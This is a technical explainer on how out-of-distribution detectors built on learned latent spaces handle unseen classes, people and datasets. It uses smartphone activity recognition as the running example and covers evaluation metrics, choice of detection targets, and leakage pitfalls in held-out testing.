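# How unseen classes, unseen people and unseen datasets defeat out-of-distribution detectors built on learned latent spaces

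## Latent-space detectors and the three kinds of shift

A neural-network classifier assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data, even when the input belongs to none of them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that differ too much from the training data for the classifier's output to be reliable. Data from the same distribution as the training set are called in-distribution (ID). A latent-space detector flags an input when the network's internal representation of it lies far from the representations of the training data.

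For example, a phone might classify short windows of accelerometer and gyroscope readings as walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Then its owner takes up running. Later, the phone passes to a new owner with a shorter stride. Finally, the manufacturer installs the same software on a wrist-worn device whose sensors sample at a different rate. In each case, the classifier still outputs walking, sitting or climbing stairs, because those are its only possible outputs.

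These shifts are common. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025), a paper on classifiers that can reject unknown activities, describes an "insurmountable gap" between the activities people perform and those a labelled dataset can hold. The survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (2025) lists new people, devices, sensor positions and datasets as separate settings, and notes that models often lose much of their accuracy in unfamiliar settings.

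### From sensor readings to a flag

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier as two functions. The first, the encoder, turns the input into a vector of numbers, called its features, and the second, the last layer, turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The latent space, also called the feature space or embedding space, is the vector space in which the encoder places inputs. The smaller image network in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) produces vectors with 512 entries, so each photograph becomes a point in 512 dimensions.

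An encoder can also learn without labels. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems*, Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025) built an activity recogniser with such an encoder, and it will serve as the running example. They cut the sensor signal into short frames, hid most of them, and trained a masked autoencoder to fill in the missing ones. They then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its features.

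Once the encoder exists, the detector needs four steps:

1. Run the training data through the encoder and collect the feature vectors.
2. Summarise the vectors. Sun and colleagues simply keep them all. Balditsyn and colleagues group them with k-means, an algorithm that finds cluster centres, while other detectors fit a Gaussian density to each class.
3. Encode the new input and score it, for instance by its distance to the nearest cluster centre or to its k-th closest training example.
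4. Compare the score with a threshold, and flag the input if the score is more unusual than the threshold allows.

Balditsyn and colleagues used more clusters than the number of activities multiplied by the number of body positions, so that walking with the phone in a pocket and walking with it on the arm could have separate centres. They set the threshold at the 99% quantile of the distances in their validation set, which holds familiar data kept out of training. The detector gives a red flag to inputs beyond that distance and a green flag to the rest. About 1% of familiar inputs will therefore cause false alarms, which are red flags on inputs the detector should accept.

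No step requires an example of an unfamiliar input, which is convenient because a developer cannot record every activity that owners might take up. But the detector then depends on the assumption, stated by Sun and colleagues, that OOD inputs lie relatively far from the ID data in the latent space. According to *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), this tends to hold for inputs from a visibly different domain and to fail for new classes from the same domain, which stay close to the training data.

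The reason is that training encourages a network to learn only the distinctions that help with its task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network trained only to separate cars from trucks may place a dog among the trucks, because telling dogs from trucks was never useful in training. Authors less often state the converse assumption, that familiar inputs must land near the training clusters. If the new owner's walk falls outside the old owner's clusters, the detector raises a false alarm on an activity that the classifier may recognise well.

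### What changes in each shift

Let X be a window of sensor readings and Y the activity that produced it. The joint distribution P(X, Y) factorises as P(X) × P(Y|X) or as P(Y) × P(X|Y). Each of the two classical kinds of shift corresponds to one of these factorisations, with the conditional factor staying fixed while the marginal changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. The inputs look different, but their relation to the labels does not change. The usual example is a new owner, someone absent from training who performs known activities. This example fits only approximately, because if one person's slow jog produces the same readings as another's brisk walk, the same X has a different Y and P(Y|X) also changes slightly.

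Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. Some months later it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and they suspect that the true share is even higher. Pneumonia has become more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray. On the phone, label shift happens when the owner moves to a fifth-floor flat. Suppose walking used to fill 30% of the day and stairs 10%, and now each fills 20%. For a window that fits both activities equally well, the odds of stairs to walking rise from 1:3 to 1:1, so P(Y|X) changes even though both activities look the same as before.

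An unseen class falls outside the definition of label shift, even though running's share of the day rises from zero. Lipton and colleagues require that every label with positive probability after the shift also had positive probability before it. Their correction estimates the ratio of each label's new probability to its old one and uses these ratios to reweight the training examples. For running, that means dividing by zero. Label shift also requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed, but P(X|Y = running) is undefined in the training data.

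Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, treat the new class separately. The k known classes may change in frequency but keep their appearance, while class k+1 has probability zero in training and may appear later. Garg et al. state that traditional label-shift techniques fail when the new class appears. Even with a batch of unlabelled data from after the shift, the share of the new class can be recovered only under further conditions on how it overlaps with the known ones. A detector that must judge one window at a time has less information than such a batch provides.

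A new dataset usually brings several changes at once. Balditsyn and colleagues trained on RealWorld, which has 15 people and eight activities, but held out running and one person. They used HHAR as the unseen dataset, which has nine people, six activities, and different Android devices and placements. Some of its activities are new to the model, and even the shared ones come from people who had different instructions. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025), a benchmark for activity recognition under shift, separates cross-person, cross-position, cross-dataset and cross-time tests for this sort of reason.

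The components of such a mixture affect some activities more than others. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) isolated one component, the sensor's position on the body, by keeping the people, device and recording protocol fixed. The distributions for walking and stairs shifted substantially, while those for static activities stayed comparatively stable. In a new dataset, sitting windows may therefore resemble the training data even when walking windows do not.

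The table compares the cases, and its hedged entries describe what one would expect on the phone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that definitions of shift often leave out some of the four quantities.

| Case | On the phone | P(X) | P(Y) | P(Y given X) | P(X given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | More stairs, less walking | Usually changes | Changes | Usually changes | Fixed |
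| Unseen subject (covariate shift) | A new owner | Changes | May change | Fixed, roughly | Usually changes |
| Unseen class | The owner starts running | Changes | A label goes from zero to a positive share | Changes where running windows fall | Fixed for known activities; no training value for running |
| Unseen dataset | New device, placement, people, perhaps activities | Changes | Usually changes | May change | Usually changes |

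Authors use these names inconsistently, so a reader comparing papers has to check how each one defines its terms. Balditsyn and colleagues define label shift in the classical way but then apply the term to their held-out running class. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) puts new classes under "concept/semantic shift", and *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calls them concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* instead uses concept shift to mean a change in both conditional distributions. Classical label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift (*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, 2023).

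From here on, "unseen class" and "semantic shift" mean an input whose true class was not in the training data. "Unseen subject" means a new person performing known activities, and "unseen dataset" or "domain shift" means data from another collection. "Label shift" has its classical meaning.

A detector's score does not reveal which of these has occurred. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a version of this for any detector that reduces an input to one number. Many inputs share the same score, so moving probability among them can produce different input distributions with identical distributions of scores. In their experiments on small photographs, common detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but the scores of different kinds of unfamiliar image overlapped heavily. The phone's software therefore cannot determine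 from a flag alone whether the owner is running or has sold the phone, and researchers disagree about which of those events should be flagged at all.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Most papers summarise a detector with two numbers. Suppose an engineer scores windows by latent distance. Twenty familiar windows score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four windows of running score 8.5, 18.5, 25 and 30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The 4 running windows and 20 familiar windows form 80 pairs. The running window at 8.5 ranks above 8 familiar windows, the one at 18.5 ranks above 18, and the other two rank above all 20. The AUROC is therefore 66/80, or 0.825. A perfect detector would get 1, and one that guesses at random would get 0.5.

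The benchmark paper *In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, as the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. In the example, accepting 19 of the 20 familiar windows puts the threshold at 19. Two of the four running windows fall below it, so FPR@95 is 50%.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) offers a rough scale, which it calls debatable, that rates an AUROC between 0.8 and 0.9 as good. Yet half the running goes undetected. Real results show the same gap between AUROC and detection rate. With an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.946 over five OOD datasets. It still accepted 29% of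 the OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Such a threshold also causes false alarms. A phone that scores a window every five seconds and rejects 5% of familiar ones will raise 36 false alarms an hour.

FPR@95 has a second meaning. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found that some papers treat the OOD inputs as the positive class. FPR@95 is then the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only four running windows, the detector has to catch them all to reach 95%, so it flags every window scoring 8.5 or more, including 12 of the 20 familiar ones. The same scores now give an FPR@95 of 60% instead of 50%. AUROC does not have this problem, since swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged. The OOD benchmarks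 cited below use the definition in *In or Out?*.

### Doubt about the label and unfamiliarity of the input

A classifier can split its output between two known labels even when the input is familiar. For example, it may score a walk up a gentle ramp as half walking and half stairs, even if the training data contain plenty of ramps. It can also output "walking" at 99% for a sprint, an activity absent from its training data. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is high for the ramp, from OOD uncertainty, which should be high for the sprint. They argue that many detectors measure label uncertainty when their designers want OOD uncertainty.

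The evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pictures that show several objects produce high label uncertainty even though they come from the training distribution. Scores based on label uncertainty separated these pictures from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, the networks classified images of striped textures, an unseen category, with as much confidence as familiar photographs.

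Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is different from unfamiliarity. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too little data. With unlimited familiar data it would shrink towards zero, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. The argument is convincing about the concepts, but label uncertainty can still be useful when data is finite. Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 0.95 with softmax confidence alone when they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes.

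Softmax confidence is one of three scores that researchers often compare with latent distance. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the detector flags an input when the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability, is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline and showed its weakness in the same paper, where a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a confidence of 91%.

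Monte Carlo dropout runs one input through the network many times, switching off a random set of units on each pass, and measures uncertainty by how much the outputs differ. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) derived the method as approximate Bayesian inference in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Balditsyn and colleagues use 100 passes.

Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. It needs no labels, and detectors use it because the network is expected to reconstruct familiar signals better than unfamiliar ones. Balditsyn and colleagues hide frames from the encoder and compute the error on those frames as the mean squared difference between the true and predicted values.

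## Deciding which shifts the detector should flag

Suppose the phone's new owner goes for a walk. The classifier correctly outputs "walking", but the detector flags the input because the stride is unfamiliar. Whether this is a success or a false alarm depends on what the detector is for, and researchers disagree about that. Some want detectors to flag only unseen classes. Others want them to flag any change in the input distribution, or any input the classifier will misclassify.

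### Flag only unseen classes

In most OOD benchmarks, the detector should flag only inputs whose class is absent from training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, support this definition for most tasks, arguing that "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, a paper on combining image classifiers, count images of known classes as in-distribution even when the lighting or style is unusual, "since the classifier should be able to classify them".

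The argument for this target is that the classifier has no correct label for an unseen class such as running, so flagging a run never discards a good prediction. The new owner's walk does have a correct label, and a better classifier would find it. Engineers also design networks to ignore differences in appearance, and Li and colleagues argue that using a network's predictions to detect those differences works against that design.

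But this reasoning assumes that the classifier works on new people and devices, and activity recognisers often do not. If the classifier labels the new owner's stair-climbing as walking, a detector built to this target should still not flag it. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions. In their broader definition, a detector looks for inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They say that in medical image classification, for example, the model may have to reject anything that deviates from its training data.

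*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading detectors of the time often flagged examples of known classes when only their appearance had changed.

### Flag any change in distribution

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that needs one detector to flag a bicycle as an unknown category and another to flag nightfall. At night the categories may be familiar, but the system will probably perform worse.

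Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, argue that benchmarks made up only of new classes produce detectors that fail on other shifts. Their own benchmark, BROAD, takes ImageNet as the familiar data and adds twelve datasets covering five kinds of shift:

- new classes
- adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors
- computer-generated images
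- corruptions such as blur and noise
- photographs that show several known classes at once

One detector in the study uses the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to a class mean measured in units of the training data's spread in each direction. In the last layer of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, this distance separated new classes from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC fell to 0.69 for computer-generated images and 0.63 for photographs of several classes. Averaging the distance over all layers raised the AUROC for corruptions from 0.83 to 0.96, but lowered it for photographs of several classes to 0.26, far below the 0.5 expected by chance.

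Guille-Escuret and colleagues agree that making a classifier robust to a shift is often better than flagging it. But they argue that raising a warning can be easier than giving the right label, and that many detectors run after the classifier without changing its accuracy on familiar data. Some inputs also have no single right label. For example, a system that searches for dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and pass it as safe.

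*From Activity Recognition to Shift Detection* (2026) applies this target to recognising activities from Wi-Fi signals. It flags changes in the sensing conditions by comparing the classifier's uncertainty with what is normal for the predicted activity. Its detector flagged 82.5% of samples from eleven shifted datasets and 5.2% of familiar samples, using a threshold set without any of the shifted data. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) also consider it important to detect both new classes and changes in appearance.

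It is hard to decide how large a change must be before the detector should flag it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step marks an obvious boundary. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) reason that nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance, because that would presuppose a perfect detector. They instead define OOD by cases, such as skin photographs with ink marks when the training photographs have none. A phone developer would have to do the same, since no two days of walking produce identical readings.

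### Flag whatever the model will get wrong

Guérin and colleagues avoid the boundary problem by defining the target through the classifier's errors. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for input x, and Ω(x) the true label. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor flags every input outside this set and accepts the rest. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same target.

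Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection catches a classifier's errors by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which test images were OOD. They ran it on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar image data with two network architectures. Even when the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector missed the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, which made up more than 7% of its errors in most tests. The detector missed a larger share when the shift was a change in appearance or an adversarial attack, and it also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

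The 7% depends on the mix of data, and the result would probably be much worse on a phone. Suppose that 1% of windows contain running, which is the unseen class, and that the classifier labels 94% of the other windows correctly. Out of 10,000 windows, it makes 100 errors on running and 594 on known activities. A perfect detector of unseen classes would catch the 100 errors on running but miss the other 594, which are 86% of all errors.

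Studies disagree about whether the choice of target changes which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that rankings by OOD detection did not reliably match rankings by error detection. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found the two rankings remarkably consistent for corruptions and adversarial attacks. But their error test for corruptions compared misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified clean ones. It left out correctly classified corrupted images, which correspond to the new owner's correctly labelled walk, so their result does not settle the case where the targets disagree most.

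Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that an unusual feature vector does not show whether the input or the model's interpretation of it is at fault, because an encoder's features depend on both. This argument applies to every latent-space detector. They conclude that developers should judge such detectors by the errors they catch, and they reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that examine the input itself.

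Classifier errors are still an imperfect target for the detector. Suppose data from a new device makes the classifier output "walking" for every window. Whenever the owner walks, the label is correct, so a perfect error monitor accepts it even though it carries no information. A detector that flags any change would flag those windows too. D_f also changes whenever engineers retrain the classifier, so they have to test the monitor again.

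The table applies the three targets to the phone.

| Window | Target: unseen classes | Target: any change | Target: errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner runs | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| New owner walks, output "walking" | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| New owner walks, output "stairs" | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| New device, known activity, correct output | Accept | Flag | Accept |
| New device, known activity, wrong output | Accept | Flag | Flag |
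| Old owner walks up a familiar ramp, output "stairs" | Accept | Accept | Flag |

Published scores depend on which shifts the detector is supposed to flag. Balditsyn and colleagues treat the held-out person and the entire unseen dataset as shifts to detect, so a detector gets credit for flagging the new person's walk. If the detector were supposed to flag only unseen classes, the same flag would be a false positive.

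### Radar images that are unfamiliar but classified correctly

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether latent distance indicates how well a classifier performs. They used a public collection of synthetic aperture radar images, which are built from radar echoes. The collection pairs measured images of ten classes of target with simulated versions of the same scenes. Engineers often train on simulated images because real ones are expensive to collect.

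Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network, each starting from different random weights, on simulated images with heavy random noise added. On a validation set of measured images, the networks averaged between 11% and 26% accuracy per class without the noise and between 73% and 92% with it.

The outlier test used the nearest-neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues. It scaled each 256-number feature vector to unit length and measured the distance to the closest vector from a reference set of noisy simulated images. The threshold classed about 1% of the reference images as outliers. The table gives the range over four models examined in detail.

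| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% | 92–98% |
| Measured, similar viewing angles | 16–32% | 69–87% | 52–78% |
| Measured, much higher viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% | 25–80% |
| Photographs of objects; pure noise | 100% | No correct label | No correct label |

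The detector flagged many more of the simulated images without noise than of the measured images from similar angles, yet all four models classified the simulated images more accurately. Removing the noise had made the images unfamiliar without making them much harder to classify. One model correctly classified 875 of the 891 simulated images flagged for it. At the higher viewing angle, the model with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, though that set has only 114 images.

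Rainey and colleagues then checked all 50 models for a correlation between accuracy and the share of images that passed as familiar. The correlation was statistically significant in only one of the four radar datasets, the measured images from similar angles, and it was modest there (r = 0.36). They conclude that data can be "in-task", meaning the model still performs its task on them, without being in-distribution, and that OOD detection is therefore not a good proxy for performance.

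The study supports this conclusion for whole datasets, but the flags gave some information about individual images. On the measured images from similar angles, all four models had a higher error rate on flagged images than on accepted ones. The most accurate model flagged 432 of 1,345 images, including 96 of the 172 it got wrong. If the detector is meant to catch errors, the other 336 flags are false alarms. A developer could reasonably accept that many false alarms if a person reviews each flagged image, but probably not if a flag shuts the system down.

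### Listing the costs

The choice of target therefore depends on consequences. A developer can start by listing the shifts the system is likely to meet. For each one, the list needs the cost of a miss, the cost of a false alarm and the action that a flag will trigger. Jaziri and colleagues point out that risks and remedies differ even among shifts of the same type, so "covariate shift" is too broad for a single row. For a fitness app, the list might look like this:

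| Expected shift | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Action after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner takes up running | Runs enter the log as walks | A known activity is missing from the log | Record "unknown"; ask for a name if it recurs |
| New owner | Wrong labels until someone notices | A needless calibration session | Ask for a few labelled minutes of walking and stairs |
| New device | The same errors for everyone who buys it | A delay in supporting a device that works | Collect labelled data before release |
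| Familiar but ambiguous movement | A few seconds of wrong labels | A few seconds without a label | Withhold the label |

The detector should have different targets for these rows. It should flag running every time. It should flag a new owner only if the classifier makes mistakes, because the calibration session is a nuisance. For a new device, the developer may want a flag on any change, since one check before release is a small burden compared with errors for every buyer. If the same sensors controlled a medical alarm, a flag for a new wearer might be justified even when the labels were correct.

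The consequences can then be weighed against error rates, such as those Dario and colleagues measured for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made errors on 20.2% of the test images. A monitor on its internal features caught errors on 4.0% of all images and rejected another 6.6% that the network had handled correctly. Combined with checks of the aircraft's position and of simple image properties such as brightness, the monitor caught errors on 9.7% of all images and wrongly rejected 31.1%.

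Let m be the harm from a missed error and c the harm from a false alarm. Using all three monitors is better than using none if 0.097m > 0.311c, so a miss must be at least 3.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the feature monitor alone, the ratio is 1.65. A missed error during a landing could easily be more harmful than that, but Dario and colleagues still judge that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

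Whether the detector should flag a shift also depends on how often that shift occurs. With the mildest random noise added, the check of image properties rejected nearly every image, although the network handled 68% of them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. If a phone changes hands only once, people would tolerate a calibration request for each new owner, but not after every unusual walk.

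Finally, each action must rely only on information available to the software when a flag appears. Latent distance alone cannot separate a new activity from a new owner, but some shifts can be detected from other data. Anthony and colleagues note that ink on a skin photograph is not recorded in the medical metadata, so a detector has to find it in the image, whereas metadata can reveal a new scanner or hospital. A phone can likewise read its own model number and sampling rate, so a simple rule can catch a new device, and latent distance is needed only for new activities and new owners.

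## Testing with a held-out class, a held-out person and a held-out dataset

Once developers have chosen which shifts to flag, they need to test the detector on data that contain them. A labelled dataset has no unfamiliar inputs, so researchers create some by holding data out. They remove an activity, a person or an entire dataset, build the system from the rest, and score the removed data as if they had arrived after release.

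A full test has four steps:

1. Remove one activity, train on the others, and score the removed one. Put it back and repeat with the next, until every activity has had its turn.
2. Do the same with people. RealWorld has 15, so leaving out one at a time takes 15 training runs. *Hi-OSCAR* used fewer runs on that dataset by leaving out two people at a time.
3. Train on one whole collection and test on another.
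4. In every run, keep some further people out of training and record them performing known activities. Use some of these people to set the threshold and the rest to measure false alarms.

In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) apply most of these steps to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They assign 60% of people to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing, then leave out each of four seizure types in turn. They set the threshold using only the validation people, so the false-alarm rate on the test people is a fair estimate of the rate for new patients.

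### Random windows make the test too easy

In many studies of activity recognition, researchers don't split the data by person. They cut each recording into short windows, shuffle them all, and put a random share in the test set. Neighbouring windows then end up in both the training and test sets. If a window has L samples and the next one starts s samples later, the two share a fraction (L − s)/L of their samples. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* that the overlap is 99.86% for one of their own settings, with L = 700 and s = 1.

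Removing the overlap does not solve the problem, because two consecutive windows from a long walk are nearly identical even when they share no samples (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023). *Too Good To Be True*, the paper that makes this point, lists 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits, including one on HHAR.

Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, tested classifiers on data from 17 people performing 33 fitness activities. Splitting the data by person instead of at random lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 10% for a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree. With overlapping windows, the drop was 16%. The scores of two weaker classifiers hardly changed, so the random split had inflated the highest scores most.

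A random split can make a nearest-neighbour detector look better than it is, just as it can a nearest-neighbour classifier. The closest training example to a familiar test window may have been recorded only a fifth of a second earlier. The distances for familiar windows are then too small, so the developer sets the threshold too low, and the false alarms appear only when someone new uses the phone.

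The loss can be much larger than 16%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a worked example with 600 short EEG segments from 30 people. Accuracy is 97.0% when segments from the same person can appear in both the training and test sets, and 71.0% when no test person appears in training. Platte and colleagues trained networks to recognise locations in a mine using phones' magnetic sensors. Across 112 matched configurations, median precision was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a new phone, and 0.532 on a new person carrying a new phone.

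The random split was also useless for choosing between models. After Platte and colleagues excluded 16 configurations that failed under every split, the random-split ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on new phones or the ranking on new people. The new-phone and new-person rankings agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.82).

Near-perfect results are therefore a reason to check how the data was split. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (Varga, 2026) examines a gesture recogniser for rescue drones that reached over 99% accuracy. Its developers had recorded six people and used a random 90/10 split. Each person supplied roughly 17% of the data, so a 10% test set was too small to hold out even one person. In the published curves, test accuracy is slightly higher than training accuracy, which Varga reads as another sign that the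 two sets were not independent.

Sometimes the test needs new data from a familiar person, for instance to estimate how often the phone will raise false alarms for its existing owner. A developer can then hold out whole recordings from another day. Tello and colleagues recommend grouping data by person or by date, so that no group appears in both the training and test sets. They also warn that the means and ranges used to rescale the signals must come from the training data alone.

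### Hiding the held-out data from every trained part

A latent-space system learns from data in up to three places: the encoder, the classifier and the detector's fit set, the feature vectors that define "familiar". Held-out data must stay out of all three, and the encoder is the easiest to overlook. A masked autoencoder needs no labels, so a developer testing with running as the held-out class may train the encoder on every available recording and remove running only when training the classifier. The encoder will then have learned to represent running, which it would not have done for a class it first encounters after release.

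*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an audit of a detector on scanned documents that measured an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The benchmark treated memos as the held-out class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector's fit set contained them, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC also rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for plain Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest-neighbour distance.

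The same paper describes a check that trains a simple linear classifier, with labels, to separate the supposedly unseen class from the familiar data, without retraining the network. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly while every label-free detector stays below an AUROC of 0.65, the class has probably leaked into the fit set. In controlled trials on small photographs, this rule detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings.

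A leak into the encoder alone would probably bias the result the other way. Suppose the developer trains the encoder on labelled running and removes running only from the fit set. Running would have its own cluster, far from the classes in the fit set, and the detector would flag it easily. The developer would not see the low AUROC that revealed the memo leak.

Developers who start from a large pretrained encoder often cannot retrain it for each hold-out, but they can at least measure how much its pretraining data overlaps with their own. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues found that the unlabelled recordings used to pretrain their encoder included 30 of their 206 subjects, and reported that these people account for at most 12% of the windows from known classes.

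### Telling a new class from a new person

If all the running windows come from people absent from training, a high detection rate may be due only to the new people. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues therefore split the windows of each held-out seizure type by whether the person's other seizures were in the training data. For one type, a common score reached an AUROC of 0.60 on new people but 0.51 on people in the training data.

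On the phone, holding out both running and a group of people in one experiment produces four sets of windows. Recordings of familiar people running test the new class alone, those of new people walking test the new person alone, and those of new people running test both together. The fourth set, fresh recordings of familiar people walking, gives the false-alarm rate for the existing owner. Pooling the four sets into one score would hide the differences between them and make the score depend on the number of windows in each.

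Some datasets do not allow this separation. In one of the two mines that Platte and colleagues used, each operator carried the same phones throughout, so a change of phone could also be a change of person. An unseen dataset nearly always has this problem. A developer can still report separate results for the activities that both datasets share and for those that are new.

### How much results vary between hold-outs

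A single held-out class or person is a sample of one. With the leak removed, the detector that Balachandran audited scored 0.911 when memos were the unseen class but 0.818 when scientific documents were. Results vary even more between people. In the EEG example from *Model validation in machine learning*, accuracy on individual held-out people ranged from 50% to 95%.

*Human Activity Recognition Based on Wearable Sensor Data* (2018) proposed handling this variation by running the leave-one-person-out test ten times, each time with 80% of the training samples. Repeating the test shows how much the result depends on the training sample, but not how a sixteenth person would differ from the first fifteen. A report therefore needs to give scores for each person and activity as well as the spread across repeated training runs.

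An average over repeated trainings can also mislead, because a developer usually releases only one trained model. Platte and colleagues found a configuration whose training sometimes worked and sometimes collapsed. Its mean score passed their acceptance test comfortably, but its 5% quantile, the score that only one run in twenty falls below, was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. They recommend using that quantile to decide whether to release a model.

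### Three shifts on one latent space

Balditsyn and colleagues tested all three shifts on a single encoder, which makes their study useful for comparing detectors. They excluded the running class and the held-out person from the training data for both the encoder and the classifier, and split the rest of RealWorld 80/20 into training and validation sets. They used HHAR as the unseen dataset.

They compared latent distance, reconstruction error and Monte Carlo dropout, setting each threshold at the 99% quantile of the validation scores. The table lists each method's running time and its "uncertainty accuracy", a metric they introduce, as a percentage. It also includes the cascade, which applies the three scores one after another.

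| Method | Unseen class | Unseen subject | Unseen dataset | Validation | Seconds per 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 77.00 | 71.18 | 54.73 | 79.64 | 226.0 |
| Latent distance | 70.19 | 72.99 | 70.29 | 80.25 | 2.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20.92 | 73.87 | 39.92 | 80.57 | 380.0 |
| Cascade | 78.52 | 71.39 | 80.25 | 78.66 | 608.8 |

Balditsyn and colleagues conclude that the best single method is reconstruction error for the new class, dropout for the new person and latent distance for the new dataset. Latent distance is also about 80 times faster than reconstruction error. But the conclusion depends on uncertainty accuracy, a metric that does not measure detection on three of the four test sets.

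### What uncertainty accuracy counts

Uncertainty accuracy is the share of windows that either the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts, or the classifier labels wrongly and the detector flags. The metric's target is therefore classifier errors, even though Balditsyn and colleagues describe the aim as detecting the shift. Flagging a window of the new person walking lowers the score if the classifier labelled it correctly.

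*Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (Krishnan and Tickoo, 2020) uses the same ratio under another name. The paper adapts it from PAvPU, an image segmentation measure, and uses it to train networks. The ratio's weakness is that it mixes the quality of the detector with the accuracy of the classifier.

Let a be the classifier's accuracy on a test set, f the share of windows the detector flags, and w the share that are both flagged and wrong. A detector that flags nothing scores a. Each flag on a wrong prediction adds to that score and each flag on a right one subtracts from it, so

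UA = a + w − (f − w) = a − f + 2w.

Because w lies between 0 and f, the score lies between a − f and a + f. If the detector flags few inputs, the score is close to the classifier's accuracy, no matter how good or bad the flags are.

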